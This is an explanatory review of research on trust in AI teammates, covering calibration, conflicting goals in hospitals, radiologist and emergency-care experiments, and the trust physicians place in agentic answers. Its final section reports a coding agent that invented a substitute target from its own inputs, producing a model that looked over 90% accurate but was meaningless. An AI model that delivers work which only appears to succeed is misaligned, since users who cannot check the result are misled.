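# Trust in AI teammates in real organisations: what field evidence shows beyond the laboratory

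## What trust in an AI teammate means

An AI teammate is an AI system that does interdependent work towards a goal with one or more people, over repeated interactions. A hospital system that alerts nurses to patients who may be getting worse can be one, and so can a software agent that writes code alongside engineers. Calling a system a teammate does not imply that it is a person. Psychologists, engineers and organisational researchers have studied for decades when people trust automated systems, when they act on the output, and whether they are right to do so. Most of what they know about AI teammates comes from short experiments, often with one person and one AI. Hospitals and offices differ from those experiments in ways that affect trust, and comparing the two requires distinguishing a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

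### What makes an AI a teammate

McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, set out criteria for a human-AI team, taken largely from an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues. At least one person and one autonomous machine agent must work towards a shared objective that they depend on each other to reach, and their abilities must complement one another. McGrath and colleagues add that the two must respond to each other's input over time, not just in a single exchange. Their example is monitoring a large radio telescope, where software cleans the data and detects anomalies while people use their knowledge of the context to work out common causes. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, reports that 76 empirical studies met a similar test, which also required the machine to have its own role and a significant degree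 of agency.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments by how team members depend on one another, using a scheme that psychologists devised for human teams. In sequential work the AI does its part and the person then does theirs, as when software proposes a label for an image and a person makes the final choice. In reciprocal work two members go back and forth, and in intensive work three or more members act together as a unit. In sequential work the person could usually do the whole task alone, and so has some means of checking the AI. In the reciprocal teams that Hughes and Habli describe, the person often cannot finish without the AI, or lacks information that the AI has. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for such systems, but trust is relevant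 wherever a person depends on a system that they cannot fully check.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on AI most often borrows its definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. If the person does not depend on the agent for anything, the question of trust does not arise.

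In organisational research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Mayer and colleagues distinguish it from actually taking the risk and from predictability. For example, a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, which makes employees unwilling to bring it.

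The two definitions describe steps in one sequence. Lee and See use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues' willingness is an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, links them through risk. People weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive, and this determines how willing they are to depend on the agent. A nurse who thinks well of an alert system may let it set the order of the morning round but not decide who goes to intensive care, because the risk is greater even though the nurse's opinion of the system is the same. Lee and See's definition is easier to apply to machines, because Mayer and colleagues wrote theirs for a party that seems to act of its own will.

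They also name three grounds on which people judge a colleague: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See adapt these for machines as performance (how reliably the system does its job), process (whether the way it works suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for, and whether people are using it for that). Purpose is the loosest match because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, benevolence requires intentions, which software of that period did not have. Purpose therefore refers to the designers' intentions instead, so judging the machine partly means judging its designers.

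Trustworthiness is how much an AI deserves to be trusted on a given task. A system that reliably spots one illness may be poor at spotting another. People can only estimate trustworthiness, and their estimates can be wrong.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output or leaving work to it, and people can do this with or without trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system but do not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague they do not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) likewise notes that people may follow an AI's output because their organisation's procedures leave them little choice, or consider the AI trustworthy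 and still decline its advice on a particular task.

According to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, many studies concerned with performance define or measure trust as reliance on another agent or compliance with it. A log showing that nurses act on nearly every alert is good evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show whether they trust the system. To learn that, researchers would have to ask the nurses or watch what they do when they are free to ignore the system.

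### Calibration, with an example in numbers

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an AI, or reliance on it, matches the AI's actual performance on the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust led the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* not to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers and lose much of their potential benefit.

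Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of over-reliance.

Suppose an AI flags 100 cases for attention and is right in 80 of them. A worker reviews each flag and either follows it or overrides it.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
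|---|---|---|---|
| Worker follows the flag | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Worker overrides the flag | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The worker agrees with 95% of the AI's 100 flags. Over-reliance is the share of wrong flags the worker followed, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of right flags the worker rejected, which is one of 80, or 1.25%. By following 79 right flags and rejecting 4 wrong ones, the worker reaches the right decision in 83 cases, three more than someone who followed every flag without looking.

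How often a worker agrees with the AI therefore does not show whether their trust is calibrated. A second worker could also agree 95% of the time but override five correct flags. This worker would decide only 75 of the 100 cases correctly and would follow all 20 of the AI's errors. A worker who overrode only those 20 errors would agree with the AI 80% of the time and decide every case correctly. A worker who overrode 20 correct flags instead would also agree 80% of the time, but would decide only 60 cases correctly.

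A worker may know that the AI is right four times in five but be unable to tell a good flag from a bad one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this worker does best by following all 100 flags. Their over-reliance rate is then 100%, even though their opinion of the AI is exactly correct. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust varies with the particular function and with the moment. Telling this worker which flags are weak would help, but telling them to trust the AI less would not.

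The table also requires somebody to establish later which flags were right, which many workplaces cannot do or do only for the flags that staff followed. It leaves out every case that the AI should have flagged but did not. Nor does it show why the 16 errors occurred. They could come from automation bias, from checks that could not have exposed the mistake, or from a rule that staff must follow the flag.

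Good calibration does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies committee cites studies in which calibration failed to improve joint performance. If the person and the AI tend to be right and wrong on the same cases, knowing when to switch between them helps little. The committee also describes situations where it makes sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, because this frees the person for something more important.

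### Four objects of trust

A person who works around an AI can have different levels of trust in the AI itself, a human colleague who uses it, the mixed team of people and AI, and the organisation that put it there. Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, imagine a nurse who forms a view of each member of the team, each pair within it, and the team as a whole. They add that a nurse's distrust of the AI may affect how far a doctor trusts it. Most research has looked at one person's trust in one AI. Ulfert and colleagues searched for work on trust in the mixed team and found 186 articles, of which four met their criteria. Two of the four were experiments, and both measured the trust of one human member.

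*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why studies should ask separately about trust in an AI and trust in the expert who works with it. In this experiment, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid choice, and in some of those an AI caught the mistake, either because the adviser called on it or because it monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. Those who saw the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it. Asking only about the AI would have missed the main effect. Like patients or legal clients, the participants received guidance they could not easily verify from an expert whose software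 they never operated. However, the stakes in course planning are moderate and each participant went through it only once, so the result may not hold for medicine.

Trust in an organisation has different sources from trust in a person. Lee and See cite research in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether employees felt supported and justly treated. They also observe that people trust engineers they have never met because the role requires education and is regulated. An AI could likewise gain or lose trust because of the organisation that uses it. A nurse with no opinion of the software may rely on it because the hospital tested it first, and another may be wary because the hospital bought it the same month it cut staff.

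Organisations, as well as individual workers, rely on AI. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a developer who uses a coding agent, and can inspect or reject its output, from an organisation that relies on the agent's work. The organisation has to consider governance, risk and the long-term effect on its software, which a developer checking a single change may never think about.

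### From the experiment to the hospital ward

In the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the most common team was one person with one AI (34 studies), and the most common goal was to win a game (20 studies). None of the experiments had people and AI negotiate from opposed positions. Hughes and Habli label many of the teams "long term" based on how long such a job would last in real life, not how long anyone took part. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) carried out a wider review of 104 studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. They classed 19% as gaming and entertainment and 9% as healthcare, and called for more research that follows teams over time and in their own setting.

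For *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people, 74% of them students, to imagine that they were marketing experts in a five-member team organising an author's book tour. Participants read profiles of their colleagues and of a new data analyst, who was described as either an AI or a human. They then filled in questionnaires and chose how the team should handle two situations. They met no teammates and did no team tasks. Because the analyst's two profiles were otherwise the same, the design isolates the effect of the label "AI" on first impressions more cleanly than any workplace could, but it cannot show what happens after six months.

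Suppose a hospital ward has a system that alerts staff when a patient may be getting worse. At three in the morning, it alerts a nurse about a patient who looks well.

A nurse who has worked with an AI alert system for a year might remember a run of false alarms last month and a night when the alert came before anyone had noticed a problem. They might also have heard about the system from colleagues before first using it. The National Academies committee includes reputation and gossip among the things trust depends on, and a participant who first encounters an AI in an experiment has neither to draw on.

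The nurse also has more at stake than a participant in a game, who only loses the game by misjudging an AI. If the nurse dismisses a correct alert, the patient may come to serious harm. If they wake the physician for nothing, the physician may take the nurse's next call less seriously.

Most research on trust in AI assumes that people share a goal. Everyone on the ward wants the patient to recover, but their other aims conflict. The nurse has several more patients to see, the physician wants fewer needless calls, the manager wants staff to respond to alerts within the target time, and the patient wants to sleep.

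Each of them also gets different information. The nurse sees the alert. The physician hears about it from the nurse by phone, and so has to decide how far to trust the nurse. The manager sees a monthly figure for the share of alerts that staff acted on, like the 95% in the example above. The patient sees a nurse come in and take blood, and may not know that software was involved.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, and to bear its consequences, before someone who can question or sanction the person who made it. If the patient gets worse, that duty falls to the nurse, the physician or the hospital, because the software cannot take it on. A nurse who knows this may follow an alert they believe is wrong, because following an alert is easier to defend at a review than ignoring one. The log of followed alerts can therefore include some that the nurse did not believe.

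## Theories of trust when goals and authority are divided

Nurses, physicians, managers and patients each want something slightly different from a ward's alert system. Most theories of trust in automation leave out such differences, and the National Academies committee criticised the field for this in 2022.

### The National Academies' critique

The committee found that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. It wrote mainly about military operations, where a squadron leader can make some decisions on the ground, but the wider strategy may conflict with other units' goals as new information arrives. The committee also criticised studies that equate trust with reliance for missing how trust develops over many interactions, and said that too little research examines how the surrounding organisation sets and negotiates goals.

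Researchers who measure trust only by reliance can report a gain in trust where there was none. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, describes a study in which assertive wording made people rely on an AI more but did not raise their trust. Another study, however, found that assertive wording had no direct effect on reliance.

The committee also argued that people may distrust an AI that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to allocate beds, drawing on data from every ward, the operating theatres and the emergency department. A ward nurse sees one empty bed and knows a patient is coming up from surgery that evening. When the AI assigns the bed to a patient from elsewhere, the decision looks like a mistake to the nurse, even if it is the best choice for the hospital. The committee offered this as a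 judgement and cited no study that measured the effect.

It then set six research objectives. Three were to study how situations and goals affect trust, how trust depends on people's ability to direct an AI, and whether cooperation could serve as a measure of trust. The other three concerned distrust, changes in trust over time, and trust in networks larger than a pair. Several draw on a 2021 model by Erin Chiou and John Lee, who also co-wrote Lee and See.

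### Chiou and Lee's relational model

The model starts from a situation in which a person and an automated agent each make a choice, and the outcome for each depends on both choices. Chiou and John Lee set this out in a two-by-two table, which they call a situation structure. The idea comes from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* also uses to identify which one-to-one interactions require trust. The outcome of each encounter influences how the person and the agent approach the next one, and trust develops over the series.

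Chiou and John Lee use the term coordination for situations in which both sides want the same combination of choices and only have to match their actions. Cooperation is necessary when individual goals differ from the joint goal, and somebody must give something up for the group to gain more. Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, illustrates cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by looking after itself, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both do this than if they both cooperate.

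The bed-allocation AI can illustrate both situations. The ward has one spare bed this morning, and another bed in the hospital will come free at six. One patient in the emergency department needs a bed, and another who is in surgery will need one on returning to the ward. The nurse can release the spare bed to the emergency patient or hold it for the surgical patient. The AI can assign the six o'clock bed to the ward or to the emergency department.

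On a quiet day, both patients can safely wait until six. Managers give the ward and the hospital the same score, which is 10 points if both patients get a bed and 0 otherwise.

| Quiet day | AI assigns the six o'clock bed to the ward | AI assigns it to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse releases the spare bed | Ward 10, hospital 10 | Ward 0, hospital 0 |
| Nurse holds the spare bed | Ward 0, hospital 0 | Ward 10, hospital 10 |

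The AI sends a message that the six o'clock bed will go to the ward. It sometimes reassigns beds later in the day, so these messages are right 90% of the time. The ward can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 points if the nurse releases the spare bed and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point if the nurse holds it. Releasing the bed is better whenever the messages are right more than half the time, so the nurse only needs to know how accurate the AI is.

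Now suppose the hospital is full. The emergency patient is lying in a corridor and will get worse if they wait until six, so the hospital scores only 4 points for a wait that long. Managers have also begun to judge the ward on its own patients alone. The ward earns 10 points if the surgical patient gets a bed, and 2 more for holding a bed in reserve during the day.

| Full hospital | AI assigns the six o'clock bed to the ward | AI assigns it to the emergency department |
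|---|---|---|
| Nurse releases the spare bed | Ward 10, hospital 10 | Ward 0, hospital 0 |
| Nurse holds the spare bed | Ward 12, hospital 0 | Ward 12, hospital 4 |

Holding the bed now earns the ward 12 points whatever the AI does, while releasing it earns an expected 9, or 10 if the AI's messages are always right. So the nurse could know the AI's accuracy exactly and still have a reason to hold the bed. If the nurse released it and the AI kept to its message, the ward would lose 2 points and the hospital would gain at least 6.

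Showing the nurse the patient in the corridor would supply missing information, but the ward would still score more by holding the bed. Managers could change the scoring to remove that incentive. The nurse might also release the bed expecting the AI to favour the ward on a day when the ward is short of beds. That depends on how the AI treats wards that have helped, which can't be judged from its accuracy. Blame matters too, because the nurse may have to answer for a surgical patient left without a bed even though the AI reassigned it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

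Hospital units protect their own resources in this way. Chiou cites research by Stephens and colleagues on how emergency departments deal with other units. Some units borrowed resources to meet expected demand without considering what others needed. Others avoided sharing because they did not think it was worth the effort, and some created a common pool that both sides could draw on.

### Responsivity and directability

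Chiou and John Lee use the term responsivity for how well an automated system adapts to the person and the situation. To work with such a system, people must be able to observe what it is doing and direct it. They must also be able to predict what it will do next, according to earlier automation research described in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* Directability means that each side can influence what the other does. A nurse who can only accept or refuse a bed assignment has little influence over the AI. The nurse would have more if the AI changed its plan when told that the surgical patient needed a side room, or offered the ward a bed the next day in return.

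Chiou tested part of this idea with a simulation in which participants assigned staff to patients in one hospital and an automated scheduler did the same in another. The two could share staff, and the scheduler was either more or less cooperative. When each transfer required a request and an acceptance, participants gave more staff to the more cooperative scheduler. When either side could give staff without this step, participants gave staff to the more cooperative scheduler at more useful times. Removing the request and acceptance step also increased staff transfers between the hospitals and led to higher joint scores. The results show that people respond to how readily a machine shares, as well as to how reliable it is. However, the simulation had none of the pressures of a real ward, and Chiou left cooperation under conflicting goals for future research.

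In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee have since begun to make responsivity measurable. They acknowledge the criticism that the relational view is still too abstract for designers to apply. Their five draft criteria are the machine's ability, its anticipation of the person's needs, a clear division of tasks, an understanding of context, and prioritisation. Prioritisation requires the machine to put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person it works with, so a responsive bed-allocation AI would still ask the ward to give up its bed.

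This criterion assumes that someone has the authority to say what the shared goal is. Chiou and Jessica Lee use a commander's goals as their example. In a hospital, managers, clinicians and patients may disagree about whether a quick admission matters more than keeping a bed ready for surgery. An AI that follows the managers' view could seem responsive to them but not to the nurse.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

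Even when goals match, calibrating trust may not improve results, because the person and the AI may make the same mistakes. Suppose a nurse and an AI each judge whether 100 patients need urgent care, and each is right about 80 of them. If both are wrong about the same 20 patients, they agree on every case, so the nurse gains nothing by choosing between the two judgements. If they are never wrong about the same patient, a nurse who always knew which judgement to follow would get all 100 right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about roughly four patients, so that nurse would get about 96 right.

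*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists the eight combinations that are possible when the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong. When the person and the AI both start out wrong, the person can reach the right decision only by rejecting an answer they both gave. Knowing how often the AI is right gives the person no reason to do that.

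*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the effect of AI advice into two parts:

Gain from advice = v(A | H) − penalty

Here v(A | H) is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from the AI's information (A) beyond what the person already knows (H). The penalty is the loss from using that information badly, for instance by trusting the AI too much. Better calibration can reduce the penalty, but it cannot add information. If the nurse and the AI draw the same conclusions from the same blood-pressure chart, v(A | H) is close to zero. The nurse may then become too confident by treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, an error economists call correlation neglect. If the penalty is larger than v(A | H), the person does worse with the AI than alone.

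*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people how confident an AI was in each prediction helped them calibrate their trust, but concluded that better joint decisions may also require the person to know things that make up for the AI's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models did not naturally meet the conditions for a joint gain on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and that prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had limited effect.

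### Trust across a team

A hospital team includes several people and may include more than one AI. Ulfert and colleagues distinguish trust in individuals, pairs and the whole team, and propose that people also judge pairs they do not belong to. For example, a nurse who sees a doctor and an AI work badly together may trust the whole team less, even if the nurse works well with both.

Ulfert and colleagues also propose that trust runs in both directions, so an AI may estimate whether a tired nurse can still do a task. The AI computes this trust from past interactions, recommendations and reputation. The framework separates a belief about how trustworthy a colleague is from a belief about the trust relationship with that colleague. This could help a manager work out why a doctor refuses to rely on an AI that a nurse accepts. But the framework covers only the trust people form at the start, and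 leaves organisational culture and the nature of the task for later work. Its eight propositions therefore don't explain how a change in a ward's targets would affect trust.

*Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming* (2020), a framework by Huang and colleagues, describes how trust spreads among everyone with a stake in the system. A person's trust in an AI affects both their trust in other people and those people's trust in the AI. In the hospital, a physician who loses confidence in the bed-allocation AI may begin to doubt the nurse who passes on its decisions, and a manager who hears the physician complain may begin to doubt the AI. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model for teams with several people and several robots, likewise combines a person's direct experience of a robot with indirect experience gained through others. Experiments have begun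 to test whether trust passes between colleagues in this way.

Trust is difficult to measure at the level of a team. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes one person's trust in the team from the pattern of trust that emerges among its members. A nurse who answers a questionnaire about "the team" may not count the AI as part of it. Telling the nurse to include the AI may change the answer by making the AI seem more like a teammate. Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because people carry out team decisions for social reasons as well as out of trust.

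### Distrust as a separate attitude

Lee and See used "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capability. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a belief that the other party may not act in one's interest. A nurse on their first day with the bed-allocation AI may have neither trust nor distrust in this sense, because they don't know what to think of it. Another nurse may consider its forecasts excellent and still suspect that managers bought it to justify closing beds. Both nurses might give a middling score on a single scale from distrust to trust.

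The National Academies committee recommended measuring trust and distrust separately. It cited studies in which highly reliable but imperfect automation eventually failed. People then split into two groups by how much they trusted it, and their general tendency to trust did not explain the split well. The committee's working hypothesis was that people switch between looking for reasons to trust a teammate and actively suspecting it, for example because they think somebody has hacked it. Many studies do not measure distrust separately, possibly because an influential questionnaire from 2000 placed trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale.

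According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, workers may see an AI that monitors their work as useful support and welcome it, or as supervision and reject it. Making the AI more accurate might not reassure workers who see it as supervision, since it would also supervise them more effectively.

### Predictions for field research

If Chiou and John Lee are right, staff whose targets conflict with an AI's recommendations will override it more often than staff whose targets align with those recommendations, even when the AI is equally accurate for both groups. Changing the targets should also affect overrides more than improving the AI would. Researchers could test this with records from before and after a change in targets, if someone can establish which recommendations were right.

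The committee's argument about wider information implies that staff will often reject correct recommendations when they cannot see the reasons for them. Giving staff the missing information should reduce these overrides where goals match, and have less effect where goals conflict. Testing directability requires comparing two equally accurate versions of an AI, only one of which staff can adjust. Staff with the adjustable version should be more willing to accept a disadvantage to their own unit to benefit the organisation.

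Huang and colleagues' framework implies that people who never use an AI will come to share the views of it held by the colleagues they depend on. A single survey could not establish this, because colleagues who agree may simply have seen the same errors. Researchers would have to follow people over time, preferably starting with new staff who have not yet used the system.

If distrust is a separate attitude from trust, reducing an AI's errors should reassure staff who doubt its competence but not those who are suspicious of its purpose. In interviews, the suspicious staff should talk more about who chose the system and what managers do with its data than about wrong recommendations.

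## What laboratory experiments found and how far they carry

An experiment can examine in an hour whether trust in an AI spreads between colleagues, which could take a year to study in a workplace. Researchers can tell some people that a teammate is an AI and others that it is a person, or ask a doctor to judge X-rays with and without software. They can also use cases with known answers to find out when someone was right to follow the AI. But participants rarely have to answer to a patient, colleague or manager afterwards.

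### Trust in pairs and in teams of three

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared all-human teams with teams in which one member was supposedly an AI. They first put students from a German university into 247 pairs, each with a designer and a software developer. Each pair had to agree by text chat on the features of a fitness app, once for students and once for people over 65. Each member knew facts that the other lacked, and every choice had one right answer. In about half of the pairs, the designer was told that the developer, actually another student, was an AI. Developers in both groups had practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot, such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotion, so the groups differed mainly in what the designer had been told.

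Designers who believed their teammate was an AI rated their cognitive trust, or confidence in a colleague's competence and reliability, at 3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.25 among those who believed their teammate was human. Affective trust, which depends on emotional closeness, was 3.40 for the "AI" and 3.51 for the human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups performed equally well. Students played the developer in both groups, so the lower rating for the "AI" can't reflect lower ability and is a small case of poorly calibrated trust.

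The students who played the AI also trusted their partners less than developers in all-human pairs, at 3.57 against 3.85 on a combined measure. They knew their partner was human, so doubts about machines do not explain their ratings. Playing a machine, or receiving the messages people send to one, may have made the conversation less friendly. A less friendly conversation could also explain some of the designers' lower trust.

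Georganta and Ulfert then added a marketing expert and ran the task with 106 teams of three. This time they found no significant difference in trust in the developer or in the team. They suggest that organisations might start by placing AI in teams with at least two people, but the evidence for this is weak because they tested pairs and teams of three in separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to a team size. The gap in cognitive trust fell from 0.30 points in pairs to 0.02 in teams of three, but the gap in affective trust rose from 0.11 to 0.23, although neither affective gap was statistically significant. With only 106 teams, the second experiment could also have missed a small difference.

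A third person may matter more by passing on an opinion. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies of how a human teammate's view of an AI relates to an employee's own. One was an online experiment about an AI without a body, with participants who had work experience. The other was a behavioural study of an AI with a body, in which participants had an incentive to choose well. In both, the teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the employee's. The link disappeared when employees considered the teammate less trustworthy.

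If this holds on a hospital ward, a doctor who praises the alert system will persuade mainly the nurses who already trust that doctor. In the observational study, however, both people may simply have watched the AI do the same things. The result also does not imply that the opinion is correct, since a respected doctor who has seen the system succeed three times could spread more trust than that record justifies.

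### Radiologists with an AI prediction

Students have little reason to know how good a fictional app developer is. Professionals may be better at judging software built for their own work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists recruited through companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays, sometimes with only the image and sometimes also with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan, none of which the AI had.

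The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own probability estimates towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Seeing its predictions improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made the diagnoses of those who were already confident worse.

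Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

To see how the errors combine, suppose that half the patients in a group have a disease. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80%.

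- If the two had independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%.
- If both had responded to the same shadow on the image and nothing else, the AI would add no information. The right answer would still be 80%.
- A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI half its proper weight takes the square root of its odds. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89%.

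If the shadow was the only evidence, the radiologist who arrived at 89% gave the AI too little weight and still became overconfident because of it. Advice to trust the AI more would push the estimate towards 94% and make the error worse. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone would never make the AI's help harmful, but ignoring the overlap can. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to both together. The algorithm in the experiment dates from 2019, and the researchers note that training might change the result.

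*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a similar experiment on how radiologists used clinical history. Without AI, the history brought their judgements closer to a benchmark that used all the information, and it helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists also saw an AI prediction, they instead moved farther from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

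Some loss makes sense, because an accurate AI leaves less for the history to add. But the loss was about 2.6 times what a model of ideal reasoning predicts, and it affected all but the most skilled radiologists. Those affected worked as hard as before, but paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

This finding is compatible with that of Agarwal and colleagues, even though one group of radiologists made too little use of the AI and the other stayed too close to it. The same radiologist can do both, because they have three sources to combine (the image, the history and the AI) and can give the AI less weight than it deserves while neglecting the history even more. Asking how much the radiologist trusts the AI would reveal neither error. Telling a hospital that its radiologists trust the AI "too much" or "too little" would also be of little use, because the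 remedy depends on which source they are neglecting.

### Advice in an emergency

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied decisions that allow far less time. They asked 35 clinicians from six US health systems, nearly all doctors, to judge 12 simulated cases of injured children, adapted from real emergencies. In each case, participants listened to a report of about a minute and a half. They had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, a neurosurgical procedure or other urgent treatment.

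Participants handled three cases without AI and three with a display that summarised the findings as they came in. In the other six, the display also recommended for or against transfusion and neurosurgery at the end of the report. The researchers scripted these recommendations so that each participant received nine right ones and three wrong ones. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

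The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the AI's summary and recommendations as with no AI, but the summary alone made no detectable difference. It is less clear how the recommendations helped. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the participant moved on to the next case before it appeared. Participants were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right.

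In 71 decisions, the participant was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared, and 34 of these decisions ended in the same wrong answer. A hospital log that recorded only the advice and the final decision would show an apparent over-reliance rate of 48%. According to the timing data, however, the participant had chosen the answer before seeing the recommendation in 26 of the 34. In two others the participant switched to it afterwards, and in six the participant made a first choice after seeing it. The recommendation can therefore have produced at most eight of the wrong answers, or 11% of the 71, though it may have discouraged participants from changing some of the other 26.

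In comments after the experiment, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One senior surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was familiar, but did not know how the AI had been trained. Some participants worried that going against the AI in a real emergency could make teammates distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A surgical trainee thought junior doctors would find it harder to go against the AI, since they might assume it had learned from the best standard of care.

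These fears suggest that a doctor might follow an AI without trusting it, to keep the trust of the team. The experiment shows that doctors expect to lose that trust if they don't follow the AI, and this expectation could change what they do even if their colleagues wouldn't mind. Every participant decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether teams would in fact react this way.

### Confidence and the quality of the work

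The trauma system did not show how it arrived at its recommendation. Agentic AI, which can use tools such as literature searches and calculators while it works on a problem, can show more of its steps. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to assess answers to 315 cases drawn from sources such as medical examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 model with its tools, the same model without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians did not know which model had produced which answer, although a visible literature search would have given them a clue.

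The physicians judged the agentic version's reasoning trustworthy in 265 cases (84%), and in 119 of these the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. They rejected its reasoning in the other 50 cases, most often because it was circular. In 15 of those 50 cases, it had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. Citations give physicians something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

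The agentic version's final answer was correct in 34.9% of cases. Yan and colleagues ran the models in June 2025, so this figure is weak evidence about current systems. The physicians still ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers first, which Yan and colleagues report as an over-reliance rate of 23.9%. This use of the term is looser than usual, because the physicians had to rank three answers from best to worst even when all three were wrong. A physician could rank an answer first without being willing to treat a patient based on it. Similarly, the researchers counted a correct answer as distrusted if it came second, even when the answer ranked first was also correct. The experiment measured which answer physicians preferred, and it provides much weaker evidence of what they would do with a patient.

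In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave each of 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent. The model had to predict which employees would leave a firm. The researchers watched the participants work and then examined what they had produced. The task came from a real hiring test, for which applicants had several days.

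The dataset contained no record of who had left, as stated in the instructions. Without guidance, the agent tended to create a substitute for that record from the same data it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but this figure was meaningless because the model was predicting something defined by its own inputs. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Four of these 11 were experts in data science by the researchers' measure.

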